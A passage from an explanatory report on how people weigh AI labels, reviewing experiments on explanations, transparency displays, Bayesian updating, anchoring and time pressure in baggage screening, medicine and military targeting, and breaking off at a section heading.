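Reasons also affect how people feel about the system. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was priced above $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's label and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the display also showed how individual features had influenced the label. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. Across the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from wrong to right 0.6 times.

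Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this had competing effects on harmful switches. The statistical model separates a direct effect from two indirect ones, through trust in the AI's competence and through a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the outcome:

−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = +0.173

Finding the AI transparent was by itself associated with fewer harmful switches, but the added trust and shifted responsibility more than cancelled this benefit. The total effect on helpful switches was +0.174, almost the same as on harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent followed it more, both when switching helped and when it harmed.

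This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The total of +0.173 relates to how transparent people found the AI, which varied widely even among people who saw the same display. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, too small to rule out chance with 200 people. Participants also rated their trust after finishing the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed it. The safest reading is that when the person deciding feels that they understand the AI, this is poor evidence that an explanation has helped.

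### Sources, their age and what the system did not see

A targeting label may depend on a photograph from last week and a database entry that nobody has checked for years, whereas an X-ray image is seconds old when a screener sees it. The display should give the date each fact was observed, because an upload date can make old data look recent. It should also show where each item originated, since three reports that repeat one informant amount to one source. Dates help only if people act on them, and people did not act on warnings about old data before the strike at Minab in Iran. For irreversible decisions, a sensible design withholds the label until someone has rechecked every source older than a set age.

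The decider also needs to know what the system could not check. The combat identification aids that Dzindolet and colleagues describe send a signal to a potential target, and a reply identifies it as a friend. A target that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed. A display that showed "hostile" instead of "no reply" would hide the last two possibilities. In baggage screening, if the display doesn't mark an area that the X-rays could not penetrate, the screener may assume that the AI has checked it and found it harmless.

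In the vehicle experiment, people could find missing inputs by comparing a map with a chart. The map showed conditions such as rain along each vehicle's route, and the chart showed which of them the software had included in its calculation. If rain appeared on the map but not on the chart, the software had left it out. This method works only if the decider has an independent view of the scene. The decider also has to judge whether an omission changes the answer, because 10% of the software's correct recommendations contained errors of this kind too. No system can list every gap. It may register a failed sensor or a dense area, but it can still classify an unfamiliar weapon as an ordinary object.

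### Other possible labels

A list of alternatives lets the screener see how close the call was and what else to check for. Suppose an AI gives an object a 45% probability of being a knife, 35% of being scissors and 20% of being a pen. If the rules ban both knives and scissors, the probability of a prohibited item is 80%, which a screener shown only "Knife, 45%" would not know. The screener also need not settle which of the two it is, unless scissors are allowed.

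A list of possible labels with their probabilities misleads when the correct label is missing. Many classifiers divide 100% among the categories they were trained on, so an object outside all of them still receives a full set of probabilities. The list therefore needs an entry for "something else", and developers need to test whether that entry's probability rises for unfamiliar objects.

### The three-level transparency model

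Many designers organise this information using the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. As Chan explains, it builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues applied the same three steps to a person's awareness of the machine.

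| Level | What the person learns | Example for a flagged bag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and its goal | It is searching for prohibited items and has marked a possible knife |
| 2 | Why, including the constraints it works under | The outline resembles a blade, and a laptop hides part of the bag |
| 3 | What it expects, with what uncertainty | About 15 in 100 alarms like this are right, and a scan from another angle would probably settle it |

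Chen and colleagues suggest that a display used under time pressure may need only Levels 1 and 3. The model suits systems that plan and act, such as those that guide uncrewed vehicles. A classifier makes few predictions about the future, so its Level 3 consists mostly of uncertainty. The model also has no separate entry for the age of data, so a designer who worked only from the three levels could easily leave it out.

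Showing more information can slow decisions. Chan reports a 2014 target classification experiment by Helldin in which showing the system's reasoning improved performance but increased decision time and workload. In another 2014 experiment, by Rovira and colleagues, extra context helped only when the task was demanding.

Tatasciore and colleagues found no such drawback when they compared a display at roughly Level 1 with one that covered all three levels. With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of correct recommendations instead of 86%, decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload. This is probably because the fuller display did some of the arithmetic for them without giving them more to read.

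The fuller display did not make students better at catching errors. They rejected 73% of wrong recommendations with it and 72% with the basic one. But they accepted more of the correct advice, and because the software was right three times in four, this raised correct decisions from about 82.5% to 86.5%. The gain would be smaller with software that was wrong more often. Other results are mixed. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Tatasciore and colleagues told participants how reliable the software was before each block. Fuller reasons helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when it was high, perhaps because they no longer checked the reasons closely. In another experiment, Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

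### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can explain a label in ordinary sentences, which raises problems that a highlighted region does not. If the model also produces the label, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reasons may not match what produced the label. An explanation may cite a suspicious link in an email when the label depended on the sender's name. If a separate classifier produces the label, the language model can only summarise the information it receives about that classifier, and the summary can add errors.

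Nguyen and colleagues used a separate classifier to label possible cyberattacks on drone networks. Standard explanation tools analysed each label, and participants saw the results either on a dashboard or through a chat with Meta's Llama 3.1 model. A control group saw only the label. The 57 participants, who had experience with AI but were not necessarily security operators, each judged 20 alerts. The classifier was right on 14 of them. The researchers deliberately included wrong labels with high confidence and correct labels with low confidence, so that participants could not rely on confidence alone to tell which labels were right.

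| | Label only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, but they almost never kept a correct answer that conflicted with the chat. Their accuracy was about what they would have achieved by always accepting the classifier's answer, which was right 70% of the time. Both forms of explanation improved accuracy because the classifier was right on most of the alerts. When only 15.4% of alarms are right, as in the running example, the same increase in agreement with the classifier would mostly add false alarms.

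The comparison between chat and dashboard is tentative. Each group had 19 people, and the reported significance tests cover all three groups together, so they do not show that the two interfaces differ from each other.

The wording of an answer matters separately from its content. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 34 people each classify three emails as phishing or legitimate alone and three with help from a language model. Of the model's answers, 79% were correct, 12% were inconclusive and 9% were wrong. About half used definite wording, such as "This is a phishing email", which multiplied the odds that a person would follow the advice by about 4.8. Participants tended to accept confident answers even when they were wrong, and sometimes ignored cautious answers that were right.

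The assistant still did more good than harm. In the phishing task, participants corrected a wrong answer after correct advice 14 times and abandoned a right answer after wrong advice three times. The study used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But wording still affects readers, and people may have less reason to check when errors are rarer.

To limit these problems, designers can link every stated reason to the evidence it describes, so that the decider can look at that evidence directly. They can test stated reasons as they would a highlighted region, for example by deleting the suspicious link and checking whether the label changes. They can also reserve phrases such as "very likely" for measured ranges of probability instead of leaving the wording to the model. A fixed, neutral question is safer than letting people type their own. Some participants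 in the phishing study included their own opinion when they asked the model for an assessment, which could have pushed its answer towards theirs.

### A minimum display for one flagged bag

The following display would suit a screener who has a few seconds to decide whether to open a bag. The figures are illustrative and match the precision in the running example.

| Item | Example | Reason for including it |
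|---|---|---|
| Label and rule | "Possible knife. Prohibited in cabin baggage." | The screener needs to know what the object may be and why it would matter |
| X-ray image with a removable outline | An outline around the suspected blade | The screener can check the label against the evidence, then search the rest of the bag without the outline drawing their eye |
| Record of similar alarms | "31 of the last 200 alarms like this were right." | The count gives a realistic probability and the amount of evidence behind it |
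| Areas not seen | "Area behind laptop not visible." | An unmarked area may be one that the AI could not check |
| Other possible labels | "Scissors, metal pen or something else." | The screener knows what else to look for in the image or the opened bag |
| Bag number, lane and time | "Bag 317, lane 4, 10:42." | The screener can confirm that the label belongs to this bag and this scan |

"Alarms like this" should mean alarms with the same label and a similar score at the same airport. Staff also need to open a random sample of the bags whose alarms looked unconvincing and include them in the count. If they open only the bags that worry them, the record will probably overstate how often such alarms are right.

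The display omits the AI's raw confidence score because the record serves the same purpose with figures that staff can verify. A screener who saw "80% confident" beside "31 of 200" would have to decide which to believe. The display also omits a written explanation because the outlined object is quicker to check than a paragraph about it. None of the experiments on confidence, reasons or chat used baggage images, so an airport should test this display against the bare label before adopting it. The test should count how often screeners reject wrong alarms and how often they accept right ones.

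## Weighing the AI's label against other evidence

A screener who reads "31 of the last 200 alarms like this were right" has to combine that record with what they see in the image. The arithmetic is simple, but the result is correct only if the screener's view adds information that was not already in the label.

### Updating the odds

Odds compare the number of threats with the number of harmless cases. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of a threat are 1 to 99. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

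likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the case is a threat ÷ probability of the evidence if it is harmless

In the running example, the AI flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, so an alarm is 18 times as likely for a threat as for a harmless bag. A screener working alone judges 80% of threats and 10% of harmless bags to be threats, so the same ratio is 8 for a judgement of "threat" and about 0.22 (20% ÷ 90%) for a judgement of "harmless".

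| Evidence so far | Odds of a threat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| AI alarm | 18 to 99 | 15.4% |
| AI alarm, and the screener also judges it a threat | 144 to 99 | 59.3% |
| AI alarm, but the screener judges it harmless | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |

If the screener suspects a bag that the AI has not flagged, the probability that it contains a threat is only 0.8%, because the lack of an alarm is evidence against a threat.

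Doctors combine medical tests in the same way. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, notes that these ratios, unlike precision, do not change with the base rate, and that a test with several grades of result can have a ratio for each. In Zhou's figures, for example, the "Warning" message of the 90%-accurate software has a ratio of 1.75. At a checkpoint with a base rate of 1%, that message would raise the probability only to 1.7%.

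### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by 8 is correct only if the screener's errors are independent of the AI's. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree for reasons other than the truth, the second test's hit rate depends on the first test's result. The ratio for the screener's judgement must therefore be calculated from bags that the AI has flagged.

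In the earlier case where clutter leads the screener to confirm 40% of the AI's false alarms, the ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the probability of a threat after both alarms is 26.7% instead of 59.3%. If the screener always agrees with the label, agreement is equally likely for threats and harmless bags, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15.4%, although the screener may feel that two observers have reached the same conclusion.

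A shared source causes the same error even when nobody defers to anyone. If an AI labels an internet address hostile because it appears on a blocklist, and an analyst confirms the label on a website that copies the blocklist, the analyst's check adds no evidence. A wrong entry in the blocklist would produce both results.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when people always treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information. When the person and the AI share little information, the advice helps. When they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a stronger AI helps. When they share most of their information, the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. The model assumes that people never learn to correct for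 the overlap, so it shows how the error affects decisions but not how common it is.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the error in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's predicted probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own. Yet the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and they made the work 4% slower. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

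To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the person's own evidence)

A person who reasons correctly has b and d equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they already know. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Underweighting the prediction alone would only have reduced the benefit, because estimates would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. Treating the two as independent can make a decision worse. The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve accuracy.

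### Label first or own view first

In this workflow, the decider sees the AI's label before making a judgment. The label directs the decider's attention and can save time, but it can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Deciders could instead record their own view before they see the label. Three experiments compared the two orders.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with an invented AI that was wrong in one case out of three. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with an assistant built on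 GPT-4.

| Experiment and measure | Label first | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Final answers correct | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Agudo and colleagues, wrong AI: correct with the AI's output off screen | 37% | 66% |
| Correct with the AI's output on screen | 34% | 43% |
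| Everett and colleagues: average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The 66% in the guilt experiment is the best result for recording one's own view first, but people made those judgements before they saw the wrong output. Once they saw it, their advantage shrank to a difference that chance could explain. In a second experiment, 260 people each judged three cases in which the output was wrong. With the output on screen, 31% of those who had recorded their own view first were right on all three, compared with 30% of those who had seen the label first.

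Few people adopted the wrong answer. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, while 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which the researchers counted as incorrect. The wrong output mostly made people unsure, which does much less harm in a workflow where an unsure person can ask for more evidence.

By contrast, the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's label changed only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI alone was right more often than they were (94%). Committing to an answer seems to have made them reluctant to change it. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the group that saw the label first did better than the group that answered first when the AI was right (96% correct, compared with 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62%, compared with 66%).

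The extra 57 seconds per case in the medical trial was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The trial also showed that doctors' answers influenced the assistant's diagnoses. Doctors in the own-view-first group pasted their answers into the assistant along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the assistant's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. A decider's first view should therefore stay hidden from any language model meant to give a second opinion.

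Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, varied from case to case whether participants answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. The task was to predict people's incomes, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers estimated each participant's chance of being right about a new case from the participant's answers to 20 practice cases and a set of rules describing how the participant decided. Participants answered first if the estimate showed they were more likely than the AI to be right, and otherwise saw the AI's answer first. They reached 76.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 72.0% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence in every case and 72.1% with no AI.

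That result does not show either fixed order is better. Other participants, who simply saw both estimated chances side by side, reached 75.8%, so much of the gain may have come from knowing who was more likely to be right. The method also needs cases with known answers for every decider, and a checkpoint has such cases only if it plants test items.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes a less demanding compromise in which analysts see the AI's recommendation but not its confidence until they have recorded a judgement. The recommendation would probably still cause much of the anchoring. In the veterinary experiment, a red flag appeared once the AI's confidence reached 60%, and at that point the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the label-first group and by 11 in the other group, so the flag itself had an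 effect beyond the confidence figure.

On this evidence, recording a view before seeing the AI's label does not reliably improve the final decision. It mainly helps by preserving an independent judgement, which auditors can measure and which can reveal a disagreement. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle such disagreements, and without that step much of the benefit is lost. Even the first judgement is hard to keep independent when screeners see only flagged bags, because they know the AI has flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged bags would restore part of the independence.

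### Five checks, in order

Suppose that school software reports a gun in a student's hand. The person reviewing the alarm can work through five questions:

1. **What did the AI see?** It may have used a single frame in which the student's fingers hide half the object. The label can be no better than that frame.
2. **How old is it?** If the frame is 40 seconds old, the student has probably moved on, and an empty corridor on the live picture does not show that the alarm was false.
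3. **What independent source could contradict it?** A camera at another angle or a teacher in the corridor could. A second program examining the same frame shares whatever misled the first.
4. **What would a harmless explanation look like?** The object might be a phone or part of a theatre costume. The reviewer should ask what else would be visible if that were so, such as a lit screen or other students in costume.
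5. **What does waiting cost?** Another ten seconds may be affordable if a teacher can see the student, but not if people are running away.

The first two questions take seconds and can show that little evidence supports the label. The third looks for evidence that needs its own likelihood ratio. The fourth supplies the half of the ratio that people tend to forget, which is how likely the same evidence would be without an attack. A student walking fast could be attacking or late for class. If 90% of attackers and 60% of students between lessons would walk that fast, the observation multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5.

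Looking for other explanations matters most when the software presents a single option. Talbert distinguishes automation bias, in which the commander can see the other possible targets, from a "triage trap", in which the software has filtered them out before the commander looks. Telling people to be sceptical does little about the triage trap. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations or other possible targets.

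### How probable a threat must be before someone acts

Even a correct probability does not settle what to do. As with the AI's alarm threshold, that depends on the penalty for each kind of error. Doctors use the same reasoning in the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* describes. For threat decisions, it gives:

probability needed to act = harm of acting on a harmless case ÷ (that harm + harm prevented by acting on a real threat)

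Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because malaria can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy (an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

Suppose checkpoint screeners can search a bag by hand, and managers consider a missed item 19 times as bad as a needless search. A search is justified if the probability of a threat is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. An alarm alone puts the probability at 15.4%, which justifies a search. If the screener then examines the image independently and judges the bag harmless, the probability falls to 3.9% and the bag can pass without a search. Of the 585 flagged bags in the running example, the screener would clear about 464. This avoids about 446 needless searches but misses 18 threats, which count as much as 342 needless searches, so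 the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 104 needless searches.

If managers considered a miss 99 times as bad as a needless search, a 1% probability of a threat would be enough to justify a search, and staff should search every flagged bag whatever the screener sees. The screener's judgement can change the decision only if the required probability lies between 3.9% and 59.3%. Managers should check whether it does before they pay for a review, and they should decide themselves how much worse a miss is than a needless search instead of leaving each screener to guess.

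More drastic actions need a higher probability of a threat. If the airport required 90% before evacuating the checkpoint, the 59.3% probability after a screener confirmed the alarm would be too low, but clearing the bag would still be reckless. The right answer is "not enough information", followed by a search. Medical models such as the one in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* handle this with a separate threshold between further testing and treatment. If an interface offers only "alarm" and "clear", the decider has to pick one even when unsure, and the record won't show the doubt.

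The value of more information is also limited. In the 5% example, examining the image saves an average of 0.18 needless searches per flagged bag. If a search takes five minutes and only time matters, the examination is worth doing if it takes less than about 53 seconds. Staff who answer "not enough information" therefore need to specify who will look next, at what, and by when. Otherwise they can use that answer to avoid deciding.

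For lethal force, this arithmetic cannot override a weapons control order such as "weapons tight", however costly a miss would be.

### When time limits turn review into approval

A screener who reviews 585 alarms in an eight-hour shift has about 49 seconds for each. If designers lower the AI's threshold to catch 99% of threats, the screener receives 2,814 alarms and has about 10 seconds for each. As the time per alarm falls, the screener's answer at some point stops depending on what is in the bag. The screener's judgement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it adds no evidence to the AI's label. The screener is only approving that label, although the record still shows a human decision for every case.

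Time pressure appears to shift weight towards the AI before that point. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts under time pressure gave their own first estimates less weight in their final estimates (0.50, down from 0.57) and the AI's advice more (0.48, up from 0.41). The change is modest and does harm only when the AI is less reliable than the expert.

However, more time does not guarantee that a person will judge independently of the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer but followed wrong advice more often, although that difference was only a trend. Extra time probably helps most when the person can use it to consult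 a source that the AI has not used.

Military critics object mainly to the speed of AI targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they raised this objection at a September hearing in Washington. Talbert shares the concern and proposes that whoever authorises a strike first state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and pause if they cannot. Talbert also proposes that, where staffing allows, someone other than the person who found the target authorise the strike, and that questioning a target take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert offers no test of these measures and warns that people under pressure may follow them without thinking.

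Delay can also kill people. A ship's crew with an incoming missile on its radar may die while an officer looks for a second source, and Talbert accepts that missile defence and the interception of drone swarms may need machine speed. Some experimental evidence supports showing the label first in such cases. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an earlier study in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's advice came first.

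This reply is strong when the threat sets the deadline. It is much weaker when the deadline comes from an hourly case quota, or when the suspected threat is a building that will still be there tomorrow. When there are only seconds to decide, commanders have to do most of the checking in advance: which flight paths are civilian, which signals count as hostile, and what the system does if nobody answers in time. Locking a door or suspending an account can be a safe default because someone can reverse it, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. The commander therefore has to choose the default for a missile launch in each situation by comparing the harm of a wrong launch with the harm of waiting.

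## How people respond to right and wrong AI labels in experiments

The checks and time limits above help only if the people deciding respond sensibly to the AI's labels. Four studies measured that response in military decisions, and their main results seem to conflict. In one, people reversed their judgement in about two thirds of the cases where an AI disagreed with them, although its advice was random. In another, Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from people. Some of the conflict is real, but much of it arises because the teams counted different things.

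### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the last five test rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

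After the participant gave a first answer, a supposed team member recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep or change the answer. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, and had either completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was right about half the time. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

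Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice contradicted their first answer only about half the time, so they may have switched in as many as 46% of disagreements. Many had little reason to keep their first answer, since on average participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 50%.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on the AI to rise and then fall with a person's AI background, an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this theory, people with no background distrust AI, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot know when to check it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with background, as they expected.

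| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. People near the peak may have both corrected more of their mistakes and made more new ones.

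The fall at the upper end is also uncertain. In the fitted model, the log-odds of changing an answer depend on the combined index x through this term:

1.289x − 1.547x²

The term is largest at x = 0.42 and gives the reported 16% at x = 1. But no participant scored above about 0.9, where the formula gives about 19%, and three quarters scored below about 0.31. The people with the most AI background may therefore have relied on the AI about as much as those with the least, but the high end of the curve is based on very few answers.

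The share of changed answers that were improvements bears more directly on judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, it rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowing about AI may have helped them judge the advice, or people who know about AI may have looked more carefully at the aircraft.

People who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who had got every practice round right. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and about 1.7 points more often with the "extensive testing" description. That description made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below the median.

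### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The lower half of the table shows how their figures change without the rounds in which the advice was right.

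| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Approximate number of rounds with wrong advice | 258 | 796 |
| Share of those rounds in which people followed it | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

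The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The table lists 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four ninths of them. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong roughly doubles both rates.

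The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice, which is why it gives 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The small remaining differences come from adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background, and probably from missing answers. An auditor who wants to know how often a wrong label misleads people should use the regression figures, because the lower figures would shrink further if the AI were right more often, even if people were just as easy to mislead.

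The 229 recorded "rejections" of right advice must include cases where cadets already agreed with the AI, because Kahn and colleagues coded right advice as rejected whenever the answer did not change. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 real rejections would mean that cadets refused right advice nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% of practice rounds right on their own.

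A rough estimate, which assumes cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, is that about 199 of their 229 "rejections" were agreements, leaving about 30 refusals in 59 chances to correct a mistake. The same estimate for the public gives about 304 refusals in 382 chances. The test rounds were harder than practice, which would narrow the difference, but cadets could still have a real advantage that the nearly identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% don't show. Those rates also cannot support the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

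A cadet who truly refuses to change an answer may distrust machines, but may also be sure of the first answer or dislike changing any answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate these motives. Comparing the AI with a human adviser is a better test of distrust in machines, and cadets changed their answers about equally often for both.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible, but it did not help here because the advice was right half the time under both descriptions.

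### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their first experiment, 135 university students worked beside a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 US adults took part online and saw either a humanoid robot or one of two machines that looked less human.

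Each participant completed 12 trials of a simulated drone mission. In each trial, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick on enemy sites and a tilde on civilian sites. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. The participant answered and rated their confidence, and the robot then gave its own answer. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

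The robot disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right, and did not analyse the pictures. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

| | Students (135) | Online adults (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
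| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. When the robot disagreed with their identifications, online participants reversed 67.9% of them for the humanoid and 65.1% for the plainest machine. Participants' uncertainty about their first answer mattered more. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

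The robot's agreement also affected people, although it carried no information. Those who kept their answer when the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, a change that a count of reversals would miss. In a real workflow, a decider with that extra confidence might see less reason to look for a second source.

Holbrook and colleagues describe the behaviour as overtrust and suggest that people might have recognised the robot as faulty because it disagreed so often. But participants had little chance to notice this in 12 trials. The random robot disagreed in six of them, while two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time would disagree in about five, or about 40% of cases (2 × 0.72 × 0.28).

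Participants' beliefs about the robot also help explain their choices. The robot told them that its programming allowed it to process such images but that it could make mistakes. In the second experiment, people rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes an adviser is more accurate than they are should usually defer to it when there are only two options. Participants' error was therefore mostly in that belief, and nothing in the experiment helped them correct it. People who make decisions with an AI's help are in the same position if they never learn how past cases turned out.

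### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare*, which Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The team's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which participants assess intelligence that either an AI or human analysts provide about a target.

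Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers had supplied the information than when an AI had. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is one study with clear limitations. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanatory features led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations.

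These results are good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically prefer intelligence from a machine to intelligence from a person. They are much weaker evidence about whether soldiers can tell a right label from a wrong one, because an approval rate measures willingness to strike. To measure whether soldiers can tell the difference, researchers need to know which targets were valid.

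Suppose 80 of 100 proposed targets are valid and 20 are misidentified. Officers approve 80 of the 100 when people supplied the intelligence and 60 when an AI did. The lower approval rate could arise in very different ways.

| | Valid targets approved (of 80) | Wrong targets approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence, officers cannot tell which are wrong | 64 | 16 | 80 |
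| AI intelligence, officers are warier but still cannot tell | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| AI intelligence, officers spot every wrong target | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the middle row, officers only raise their threshold for approving a strike. They reject four more wrong targets but also 16 more valid ones, and they still approve 12 of the 20 wrong targets. One in five approved strikes is wrong, the same share as with human intelligence.

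The same doubt applies to the effect of detailed information. If it raised approvals of AI-sourced strikes to the level of human-sourced ones, officers may have approved more valid targets, more wrong ones or both. Approval also involves more than the threat decision, as an officer can accept that a target is hostile and still refuse the strike because too many civilians would die.

### Comparing the results on one scale

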